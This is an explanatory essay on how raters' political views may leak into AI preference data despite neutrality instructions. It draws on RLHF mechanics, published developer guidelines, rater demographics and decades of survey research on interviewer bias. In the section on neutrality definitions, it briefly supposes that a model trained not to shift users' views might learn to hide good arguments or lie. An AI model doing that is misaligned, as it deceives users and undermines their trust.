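# Raters' Political Leanings and Neutrality Instructions in AI Preference Data

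## What is preference data, and how could a rater's politics get into it?

Preference data are records of which of two computer-written answers a person judged to be better. Chatbot developers use them to turn a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, into an assistant whose answers people like. The best-known procedure for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, annotators or labellers, and most of them are paid. Some of the answers deal with abortion, immigration or taxes, and raters' own political views could affect how they judge them. Developers therefore often give raters a neutrality instruction, a written direction not to favour a political side or let their own opinions affect the judgement. It is not obvious that such an instruction works. It is also unclear how much harm follows if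 it fails, because a rater's opinion can affect what users read only indirectly, through several stages of training.

Many comparisons now come from language models rather than human raters. Nathan Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that nobody outside the companies building the latest models knows how much of their preference data comes from humans and how much from AI.

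### From a choice to a training example

A rater sees a prompt and two answers. In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject, the prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer is that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other is that it is "basically just physics". The rater picks the first. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a training example called a preference pair.

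That record leaves out much of what the rater thought. Some interfaces let raters mark how much better one answer is on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the mark to a win or loss before training, as Lambert describes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that preference labels also show which answer a rater preferred "but not why". Both answers may be wrong or slanted, since the rater only had to prefer one to the other.

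OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and unusually well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so one person's taste on one prompt could enter the data 36 times.

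The pairs then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. What ties scores to choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training infers the scores from raters' choices. Each time a rater chooses A, the training procedure raises A's score relative to B's, and raises it more if the reward model had expected the rater to choose B. If raters choose A 73 times in 100, the gap settles near 1. Lambert calls the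 formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Training with it changes the scores by the same amount whether a rater chose an answer out of party loyalty or for its accuracy.

In the last stage, the developer tunes the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable than in the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the change in an answer's log probability in place of the score, so raters' politics can affect the model through their choices in the same way.

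### Four links

For a rater's politics to reach a user, four things have to be true:

1. The rater holds a view that bears on the answers.
2. That view changes which answer the rater chooses.
3. The changed choices change the reward model's scores.
4. The changed scores change what the finished model writes.

(DPO combines the last two links into one.) Evidence for one link doesn't establish the next, because the influence could stop at any of them.

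A rater's politics may not influence their choices, for instance because they have no opinion on the issue. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In Philip Converse's classic 1964 study, many respondents who were asked the same political question months apart answered it more or less at random. A rater may consistently vote for one party and still have no view on zoning law. A rater who does have a firm view may set it aside, which is the purpose of a neutrality instruction. When choices are pooled, raters with opposite politics may offset one another, or the political pairs may be too few to matter among thousands about recipes and spreadsheets. There is separate evidence on how pooled choices affect model behaviour.

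It is also unsafe to infer raters' politics from a reward model's political lean, because a reward model can acquire values from the language model it is built on. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that open-source reward models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning statements paired with them by topic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In earlier work, researchers had used reward models to score every possible one-word reply to a question about the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference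 data. Christian and colleagues traced differences of this kind to the underlying language models, then found them again in reward models they trained themselves with identical data and settings. They measured broad values such as achievement and friendship, so their study does not explain the left-leaning scores.

The closest thing to a published account of how bias could travel from raters to a tuned model is about stress rather than politics. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work out how a shift in distressed raters' choices could pass into a reward model and then into a tuned model, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the size of the effect in a real system. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists whether raters "follow instructions or their own values" among the field's open questions. He also observes that because commercial RLHF is closed,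 the path from data to behaviour is largely unaudited.

### Three routes into a choice

A neutrality instruction is meant to keep a rater's political views from affecting their choices. Those views can affect a choice in at least three ways, and an instruction is unlikely to work equally well on all of them. The example pairs below are invented.

The most obvious way a rater's politics can get into preference data is that the rater picks the answer they agree with. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Answer A is in favor because a raise would lift working families out of poverty, while Answer B is against it because small firms would cut jobs. Both answers are clear, accurate and the same length, and a rater who supports the raise picks A. Raters can notice themselves doing this, and an instruction can explicitly forbid it.

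In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph received, on average, less than 10% lower approval than answers that took the participant's own side. This makes it plausible that raters' politics enter preference data because they favour answers they agree with, and hints that the effect may be small when a balanced answer is available. But participants rated one answer at a time, and a forced choice between two answers can be decided by a small difference in liking, so the study doesn't show how many choices would change. It also asked for participants' personal approval, which a neutrality instruction tells raters to leave out.

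A rater's politics can also affect which sources they trust. Suppose a prompt asks whether crime is rising in American cities. Answer A says it is falling and cites CNN, while answer B says it is rising and cites Fox News. The rater has a few minutes and cannot settle the question independently, so they have to decide which source to believe. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 adults, found that 58% of Democrats trust CNN and 58% of Republicans distrust it, while 56% of Republicans trust Fox News and 64% of Democrats distrust it. Both groups include people who only lean towards the party. Two raters told to choose the more accurate answer can therefore choose opposite answers in good faith. A reminder to be neutral may do little here, because neither rater feels that they are taking a side.

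A rater's politics can also affect which wording or style they prefer. Suppose someone asks whether they will owe tax on a house their father left them, and two answers give the same facts, but A says "estate tax" and B says "death tax". *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2010 study of American news outlets, which found that right-leaning outlets tended to use expressions common among Republican legislators, such as "death tax" and "war on terror", while left-leaning outlets tended to share the vocabulary of Democrats. A rater may find one phrase more natural after years of reading it. The preference may also have nothing to do with political words. If the conservatives in some pool of raters liked short, blunt answers and the liberals liked long ones with caveats, their choices on cooking questions would differ by party, even if nobody was thinking about politics.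 Training on either group's choices might change the model's manner without changing its stated positions, and a test built from political statements would miss the change.

### What counts as a leak

Rater lean is the part of a rater's judgements that varies systematically with their political views. A leak is rater lean that persists despite neutrality instructions and changes the labels or the model trained on them. Labels can be disputed or slanted for several other reasons, so both parts of the definition matter.

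Random error is the most common of them. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and some of the remaining 27% must have been haste, fatigue and misreading. Such errors favour left-leaning answers as often as right-leaning ones, so they average out as labels accumulate, but a political lean does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example about stress that applies directly to politics. Suppose a fifth of all judgements come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to choose one kind of answer. If the rest choose it half the time, the overall rate is 53%, however many more raters of the same mix the developer hires. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score that kind of answer about 0.12 higher than it otherwise would.

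Careless raters can also shift labels in a consistent direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Far fewer verdicts would have flipped if those raters' errors had been evenly scattered. A systematic shift in the labels is therefore not enough to show that raters' politics influenced them. The shift also has to correlate with the raters' politics.

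A developer's instructions can also slant preference data. If guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that use a transgender person's chosen pronouns, critics may call the resulting labels left-leaning, perhaps rightly, but a conservative rater who follows the rule has not leaked their own politics into the data. Whether a rater's political influence counts as a leak depends on what the developer wanted raters for, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to read. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public with some right to decide how the system behaves. Under the authority model, the developer recruited raters for their own political views, so expressing those views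 is not a leak. A neutrality instruction makes sense only where the developer does not want those views. Coyne adds that many instructions leave the role unclear, so one rater applies company policy, another a private standard, and a third a guess about the community, which makes it hard to say what would count as a leak.

The influence of a rater's politics is hardest to separate from reasonable disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair, and found clearly diverging choices in more than 30% of the examples. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters on which careful people can differ, such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Reward models trained in the standard way still scored many of the pairs raters disagreed on as if one answer were clearly preferred.

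Raters can also disagree about what counts as neutral. For example, when asked whether a carbon tax would work, one answer might give supporters and opponents equal space, while another reports what most economists think and then notes the objections. Two raters who both want to be neutral can disagree about which answer is neutral, and repeating the instruction won't resolve the disagreement. A more specific rule would settle which answer they should prefer, but the developer would be choosing that rule and any slant that came with it.

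If that disagreement happens to follow party lines, the labels will look the same as if the raters' politics had leaked into them. One way to tell the two apart is to switch to a topic where most expert opinion favours the other party. A rater who still prefers equal space has a view about what neutrality requires, while one who wants equal space only when the experts are against their own side is letting their politics affect the labels.

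## What are raters told about neutrality, and who are the raters?

Developers publish few of the instructions they give raters, and much of what the public knows about the political ones comes from OpenAI. In early 2023, conservative commentators were accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias, and OpenAI apparently responded with a blog post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The company said that its guidelines forbid reviewers (its word for raters) from favouring any political group, and that any bias that emerged anyway was a bug.

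### What developers tell raters about politics

OpenAI released part of the guidelines with the post. Kopytoff (2023) notes in *‘I can’t answer that’* that they date from July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. A section on "culture war" topics lists abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights and other conflicts over values and lifestyle.

The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces OpenAI's rules for political topics. ChatGPT should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements, and should break a politically loaded question into simpler factual ones where it can. It shouldn't side with a party or judge one group as good or bad. If a user asks for an argument in favour of something, it should usually write one. OpenAI's example is an argument for using more fossil fuels, which ChatGPT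 should provide "without qualifiers". It shouldn't argue for ideas or acts that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery or terrorist attacks.

Most of this amounts to refusing to take sides. Offering several viewpoints goes further, towards balance, but the rules don't specify how many viewpoints an answer needs or how much space each should get.

Nearly all of these rules cover what ChatGPT should write, and hardly any cover what raters should do with their own opinions. That can make a rule easier to follow, because a rater who worries about climate change can see that one answer about fossil fuels carries a disclaimer and the other doesn't without feeling neutral about the subject. The exception for dangerous ideas leaves more room for raters' politics. A rater who believes that abortion kills children could sincerely count an argument for abortion rights as promoting massive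 loss of life, and another rater might feel the same about an argument for communism. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not write detailed instructions for every case, and some of its guidance was as general as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". It also answered reviewers' questions in weekly meetings, so raters received guidance beyond the published text.

OpenAI's earlier instructions contained less about politics. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. The closest their published instructions came to a political rule was a warning against biased language about particular groups.

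OpenAI has since published its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* describes the first version as guidelines for human labellers. OpenAI warns that the public text of a later version, *Model Spec* (2025), may not include every detail. For contested topics, OpenAI now speaks of objectivity, and its *Intellectual freedom by design* describes a chatbot that should be objective by default. An objective answer can take a side. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the objective answer is no, but a rater told only to "avoid taking a position" might prefer a list of viewpoints.

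Leaked documents show more recent instructions. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of answers. One guide asks for answers that are helpful, accurate, clear and suitably warm. Contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. None of these criteria is political, but politics can still affect how raters apply them. Raters must judge accuracy on contested topics using whatever sources they trust, and they have to guess what the user meant when they summarise a loaded question.

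Google's contractors also work from guidelines. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes the newspaper's account of a worker on projects that included Gemini, Google's chatbot. She chose whichever of two answers fitted the guidelines better and rated it for any violations. Researchers call this prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply the developer's rule rather than give their own view, as they would in descriptive annotation.

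xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has asked for a particular correction. Business Insider revealed its instructions to the "AI tutors" who train its chatbot, Grok. CBS News and Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* both rely on Business Insider's reporting, so they are not independent confirmation of it. According to CBS News, xAI told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. If Grok's answers moved to the right as a result, that would be company policy rather than a leak.

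The onboarding documents also contained more even-handed rules. They said Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. The second rule doesn't explicitly favor either side, but tutors must decide which side has merit to apply it, and their own politics may well affect that decision.

Sometimes an AI model applies the rating instructions instead of a person. Anthropic has an AI system judge answers against a written list of principles, though it confirmed to Cox that it uses human review as well. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* therefore draws too sharp a contrast between Anthropic's method and OpenAI's use of human feedback.

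### Four things "be neutral" can mean

A rater who reads "be neutral" could take it in at least four ways.

OpenAI's ban on favouring a political group is close to telling raters to ignore their own views. It removes one reason for choosing an answer but doesn't supply another, so raters still need a standard, such as accuracy or helpfulness.

Some instructions require mirror-image requests to be treated alike. For example, a chatbot that writes a joke about one party's leader should write one about the other's. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes such instructions for an AI judge, which compares how a chatbot answers the same type of request about a topic associated with the left and one associated with the right. Warning signs of unequal treatment include dwelling on a policy's drawbacks while ignoring its benefits, and "nut-picking", which means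 presenting a side's most extreme or embarrassing members as typical.

An answer should describe each side as that side would describe itself. Opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights should both recognise their own reasons in it. OpenAI's rule about describing viewpoints encourages this, but a chatbot could follow the rule and still use one side's vocabulary for both.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines neutrality as "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on every side. They don't have to like the answer or agree with the rest of it. A developer surveys people on each side of an issue and picks the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides reach. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's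 "neutral point of view" policy.

Stray rejects some simpler definitions before settling on this definition, including that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's political views. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues in early 2024, conversations with several language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model until that effect disappeared, but the model might learn to hide good arguments or lie to stop people from changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a writer can mislead by choosing which true facts to include.

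The obvious objection to equal approval is that one side may be wrong. The Verge gives the example of climate change. Many right-wing outlets promote the discredited view that warming is part of a natural cycle, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot should give that view space just because a vocal group believes it. Stray concedes that the method won't always give an ideal result, but defends it as a democratic default when nobody has more specific knowledge. Under xAI's rule against false balance, raters instead have to decide which side is right.

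Raters can prefer different answers in the same pair depending on which of the four meanings they use. Suppose a user asks whether voters should have to show photo ID. The answers and survey figures in this example are invented.

- Answer A gives each side's commonest argument in words that side would use. Supporters think ID stops fraudulent votes from cancelling honest ones, and opponents think it takes the vote away from citizens who can't easily get an ID.
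- Answer B describes both positions in flat, official language, then adds that voter impersonation is very rare and that studies have found little effect on turnout. Assume that its summary of the research is right.

Suppose also that the chatbot had earlier answered a question about automatic voter registration, an idea more popular on the left, by giving each side's argument and no research. Suppose too that A covers only one of the opponents' several objections, so 80% of ID supporters but 55% of opponents feel that it fairly includes their view. For B, the figure is 60% on both sides.

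| Meaning of "neutral" | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore your own view | B, if the rater falls back on informativeness | B tells the user more |
| Treat mirror-image requests alike | A | B would test a right-leaning proposal against research when the chatbot hadn't done so for a left-leaning one |
| Describe each side as it would describe itself | A | Each side would recognise its own words |
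| Seek equal approval | B | Both sides reach 60%, against 55% for A |

Small changes in the example would change the results. If the chatbot had cited research on automatic registration, treating the two requests alike would favour B. Equal approval can also conflict with high approval. If only 50% of each side had approved of B, approval of B would still have been more equal, but A would have satisfied more people on both sides. Stray's rule of choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides reach would then favour A, by 55% to 50%.

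An ordinary rater couldn't apply all four meanings of neutrality. A rater who sees one prompt and two answers can't see how the chatbot handled the mirror-image request, and can only guess what a survey of both sides would find. Developers who want either of those kinds of neutrality have to collect different data, such as paired prompts or approval ratings from people on each side.

### Who the raters are

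Figures about OpenAI's raters are old and come from a small group. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up half of the company's raters. That figure is based on a voluntary survey that Ouyang and colleagues sent to the InstructGPT contractors, which 19 people answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The survey didn't ask about politics, and an American left-right scale might have suited many of them badly, since a rater in Manila could oppose abortion and have no opinion on American gun laws.

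Selection can affect the political makeup of a group of raters even when nobody asks about their politics. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, and political texts could count as sensitive. If liberals and conservatives differ on what is sensitive, this test could have favoured whichever side the researchers were closer to, but there is no evidence on whether it did.

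*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that in 2022 Anthropic used only raters based in the United States. It hired them mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the most prolific workers. About 68% were white, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Younger Americans and graduates lean Democratic on average, so these raters may have too, but this is a guess based on demographics. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed only that it works with outside platforms that engage and manage the workers.

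Recruitment has changed since then. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, moved from low-skilled labelling towards better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI began relying more on other suppliers, including Mercor, which recruits experts. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a Canadian graduate who spent four to five months looking for entry-level media work before joining xAI as a trainer for Grok. Doctors, lawyers and journalists may differ politically from Mechanical Turk workers, so findings about earlier raters may not apply to them.

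The numbers are also much larger. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors. Employers fired some of them for having AI do their work, which the rules forbid. Judgements made that way may reflect a chatbot's political slant instead of the rater's. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These few anonymous accounts don't show how common either practice is.

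*Aya Model* (2024) describes human evaluation of a multilingual model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The team recruited raters for the languages they spoke and did not formally ask about their social backgrounds. It said it did not believe raters' backgrounds had affected the data, but it lacked the information to check.

Academic researchers seldom report their raters' politics either. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how raters were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1%. The team also checked 72 tasks from a separate set of 41 papers by hand. None reported raters' political orientation, though the team cautions that researchers may have collected this information without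 reporting it. They recommend reporting politics where it may affect the judgements, as in work on hate speech or political stance.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had six raters, all living in Germany, judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The researchers recorded the raters' ages, genders, ethnicities and first languages but did not screen them by politics. They list this as a limitation because political views may affect how people read such comments.

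Researchers can ask raters about their politics, though. *COBRA Frames* (2023), a study of offensive statements, invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada to give their political orientation. Of the 109 who passed the qualification tests, 64 identified as liberal, 21 as conservative and 24 as neutral. This is a reason to doubt that crowdworkers are politically balanced by default, but the study covers one small group doing a different task from comparing chatbot answers.

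### What the US government requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to show "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

The order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Written guidelines that tell raters to favour one side's positions would be deliberate, so they could fall under the rule. If raters' own leanings affected their ratings, that would be harder to call intentional. The order doesn't restrict whom developers may hire as raters or require them to disclose raters' politics.

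## What has survey research learned from training interviewers to be neutral?

Survey organisations asked people with opinions to do neutral work long before AI developers did. Their method, standardised interviewing, turns neutrality into a set of tasks. The interviewer reads each question exactly as worded. If an answer is unclear, the interviewer asks a follow-up question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "What do you mean by that?" rather than "So you're against it?". The interviewer shows no opinion, even when the respondent asks for one, and records what the respondent said.

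Under these rules, an interviewer makes far fewer decisions than a rater who reads "be neutral". But an interviewer who must stick to the script can't explain a confusing question. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) note in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* that several studies found less biased answers to complex questions when interviewers could discuss the questions more freely. That freedom may also make the answers depend more on who is asking.

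An interviewer effect is a difference in survey answers that is due to who asked the questions or recorded the answers. Few studies of these effects have compared trained interviewers with untrained ones. Most measure how much influence interviewers still have after training.

### Do interviewers' politics show up in the answers?

The first published study of interviewer bias seemed to find a large effect. In 1929 the American sociologist Stuart Rice examined interviews with about 2,000 people who had applied for public charity in New York City. Twelve skilled interviewers from social agencies had asked the applicants why they were destitute and had also given their own explanations. Rice concentrated on two of the interviewers. Textbooks usually describe one as a supporter of Prohibition who blamed drink, and the other as a socialist who blamed industrial conditions.

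The National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, reviewed Rice's work in *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953). It reported that the applicants' recorded explanations differed between the two interviewers by up to 23 percentage points (11% against 34%), and the interviewers' own explanations by up to 44 points (29% against 73%). Rice concluded that the interviewers had passed their views on to the applicants. NORC replied that he hadn't shown this, because he didn't report how the interviewers had worded the questions or whether they had seen similar people, and he had probably picked out the largest differences. It called the findings uninterpretable. Still, the largest gap was almost twice as big when the interviewers gave their own judgement, which is the part of their job closest to a rater's.

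Whether two interviewers saw similar people turns out to matter a great deal. NORC describes a Gallup survey from around 1940, with about 12,000 interviews, that asked whether the United States should help England at the risk of war. Interviewers who favoured helping reported that 60% of their respondents agreed with them. Interviewers who wanted to stay out reported that only 44% of theirs favoured helping. That looks like a 16-point interviewer effect, but the gap was large in small towns and farming areas and didn't clearly appear in big cities. An interviewer in a farming town mostly interviews people from that town, who often share the interviewer's views because they live in the same place, read the same paper and do the same work. Their answers would match even if the interviewer had no influence at all. (Small-town respondents may also have known the interviewer and answered accordingly,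 so the survey can't settle the matter.)

Random assignment solves this problem. If researchers randomly choose which interviewer calls which household, interviewers on each side of an issue get similar respondents on average, so any difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the interviewers.

The Swiss Household Panel, a yearly telephone survey, works this way. Lipps and Lutz (2010), in *How Answers on Political Attitudes are Shaped by Interviewers*, used its data from 2004 to 2008 because the panel had asked respondents four political questions and had interviewers answer the same questions on paper. In respondents' first interviews, 48% favoured joining the European Union when their interviewer did too, against 43% when the interviewer was opposed. The gap was about three points on whether foreigners should have the same opportunities as Swiss citizens, and about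 seven on raising social spending. A question about the environment and economic growth showed no consistent pattern, and Lipps and Lutz dropped it. The other three effects remained after adjusting for respondents' age, sex, education and political interest, though two were only just statistically significant.

These effects are small, but the interviewers were working under rules meant to prevent them. Lipps and Lutz found no sign that interviewers wrote down their own opinion when a respondent hadn't understood the question. They suspect that interviewers gave unintentional hints, and better-educated respondents, who may pick up hints more quickly, were somewhat more affected. Experienced interviewers had, if anything, more influence, contrary to what Lipps and Lutz had expected, although the result was barely significant.

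NORC found that an interviewer's party had no effect on which party voters moved towards, though many people would expect one. In Elmira, New York, researchers interviewed the same voters more than once before the 1948 presidential election. Among 187 voters who had a Republican interviewer first and a Democratic one second, 11% moved towards the Republicans and 10% towards the Democrats. Among those who had them in the reverse order, the figures were 11% and 12%.

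The effect was much larger in Uganda, where Di Maio and Fiala (2018), in *Be Wary of Those Who Ask*, randomly paired interviewers with respondents. The choice of interviewer hardly mattered on many questions, but it could account for more than 30% of the variation in answers about political preferences. That figure covers everything about the interviewer, not just politics. Huddy, Billig and colleagues, in *The effect of interviewer gender on the survey response*, found a milder version of this pattern in two local surveys with random assignment. Respondents gave slightly more feminist answers to female interviewers, and the difference was somewhat larger on controversial political topics. Checking interviewers on uncontroversial questions can therefore make them look more neutral than they are, and the same could be true of raters.

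Two Hungarian studies differ on how much interviewers influence respondents' political answers. Németh and Luksander (2018), in *Strong Impact of Interviewers on Respondents' Political Choice*, analysed a face-to-face survey and found that the interviewer mattered as much to a respondent's choice of party as where the respondent lived. Respondents tended to prefer a party similar to their interviewer's. The statistical model estimated the influence of place and interviewer together, which helps separate the interviewer's influence from the neighbourhood's but is a weaker safeguard than random assignment. Stefkovics (2023), in *The association between the interviewers' and the respondents' political attitudes*, studied a large telephone survey and found that interviewers had only weak effects on the answers people gave but strong effects on whether they answered at all. Interviewers who were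 reluctant to state their own party or ideology recorded many more missing answers when they asked respondents the same questions.

Something similar could happen with raters if the software lets them skip a pair or call it a tie. Those who dislike politics might pass over the political pairs and leave them to colleagues with stronger views. The labels would then lean towards whichever side had more of those colleagues, even if no rater had changed a choice.

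A study of American polls shows how easily researchers can mistake this kind of selection for influence. *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, by Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes, combined 36 datasets from the 2008 presidential campaign, covering more than 220,000 registered voters. Among people interviewed by a Black interviewer, 43.9% said they would vote for Barack Obama, against 42.0% among those interviewed by a white one. Differences in who took part explained 78% of this gap, which could otherwise look like people adjusting their answers to please the interviewer. For example, Black interviewers had persuaded more Black people to take part (8.2% of their respondents, against 6.7%). If raters can choose their own tasks, a comparison of liberal and conservative raters has the same weakness, which researchers can avoid by giving both groups the same pairs.

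### When the interviewer is the judge

Unlike interviewers, raters have no respondent to influence. The two answers on the screen stay the same whatever the rater's tone of voice, so the hints that Lipps and Lutz suspected have no equivalent. This is a reason to expect less bias from raters. However, a rater's own judgement is the data, whereas an interviewer is supposed to record someone else's opinion. The most relevant survey research therefore concerns cases where interviewers have to make their own judgements.

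Two large NORC field experiments compared the results that different interviewers got. In Cleveland, ten pairs of interviewers worked in matched samples of households, and only five of 45 questions about shopping, travel and opinions showed significant differences within the pairs. In Denver, 45 interviewers received equivalent assignments, and most of the opinion questions with fixed answers again showed no significant differences. But the Denver interviewers also had to judge for themselves how hostile a respondent was and what condition the home was in. They differed sharply on those ratings, even though they had the same training and were fairly interchangeable when recording respondents' answers.

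Ambiguous answers seem to let interviewers' opinions influence what they record. NORC's staff asked a national sample whether Russia would be more likely or less likely to attack Western Europe if America sent military supplies there. Only half the questionnaires included the option that it would make no difference. Without that option, many people gave answers that fitted neither choice, and the interviewer had to decide what to record.

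| Interviewer's own view | "Less likely" recorded, middle option missing | "Less likely" recorded, middle option offered |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view (less likely) | 55% | 42% |
| Minority view | 40% | 41% |

The middle option reduced a 15-point gap to one point. A rater who must choose between two answers of about equal quality is much like an interviewer without that option, and allowing ties may do more to keep politics out of the choice than another reminder to be neutral. Interviewers with the majority view recorded too many answers that matched their own, while those with the minority view recorded too many "don't knows". NORC therefore doubted the common advice to hire equal numbers from each side and let their biases cancel out.

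An interviewer's expectations can matter even more than their opinions. In another NORC experiment, 117 people, most of them with interviewing experience, listened to two recorded interviews in which an actor played the respondent. One respondent was a provincial isolationist, and the other was a well-read supporter of American involvement abroad. The experimenters had inserted the same lukewarm answer about foreign spending into both recordings, an answer that independent judges had taken to mean America was spending about the right amount.

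Among interviewers who thought spending was about right, 78% recorded the answer correctly when it came from the supporter of involvement, but only 20% did when it came from the isolationist. Among those who thought America was spending too much, the figures were 61% and 19%. The interviewers' own opinions made a difference of at most 17 points, which could have been chance, while their impression of the speaker made a difference of 42 to 58 points.

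Neutrality instructions usually warn raters about their own opinions, but raters may also misjudge slant because of what they associate with particular phrases. Suppose a chatbot's answer on policing opens with a phrase that a rater associates with left-wing activists. The rater may then read the rest as more slanted than it is. A conservative and a liberal rater could both make that mistake, and comparing their choices wouldn't reveal it. Their choices will differ by party if they associate different phrases with slant, even though neither meant to favour a side.

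A more recent example of interviewers acting as judges involves race. In the 2012 American National Election Study, a major survey of American voters, interviewers ended each face-to-face interview by rating how politically informed the respondent seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They had no specific instructions for choosing a rating. White interviewers rated Black respondents lower than Black interviewers did, by 0.44 points before the election and 0.67 points after it. Those gaps remain after adjusting for respondents' scores on factual questions, age, sex, education and some other characteristics. Among respondents of all races, ratings also fell steadily as the respondent's skin was darker relative to the interviewer's, with a difference of about 0.37 points between the two ends of that range.

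The gap isn't a pure measure of bias in the interviewers' judgement, because interviewers and respondents were probably not paired at random, and some Black respondents may have been more guarded with a white interviewer and so seemed less informed. The survey also shows a lean by race rather than party. But the task resembles rating AI responses in the way that matters most here, since trained people with no rule to apply had to judge quality from a general impression, even though they had just heard the same person answer factual questions.

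An older result with committed partisans points the other way. For *Experimental Comparison of a Statistical and a Case History Technique* (1931), the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer had four judges rate the attitude to Prohibition revealed in each of a set of documents. The judges were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.96 out of 1. Stouffer worried that people with strong feelings about alcohol would do worse, so he gave 99 of the documents to two Illinois campaigners, the head of the state's Anti-Saloon League, which supported Prohibition, and the secretary of a group that opposed it. The two men surprised him by agreeing with each other almost as closely as the four judges did.

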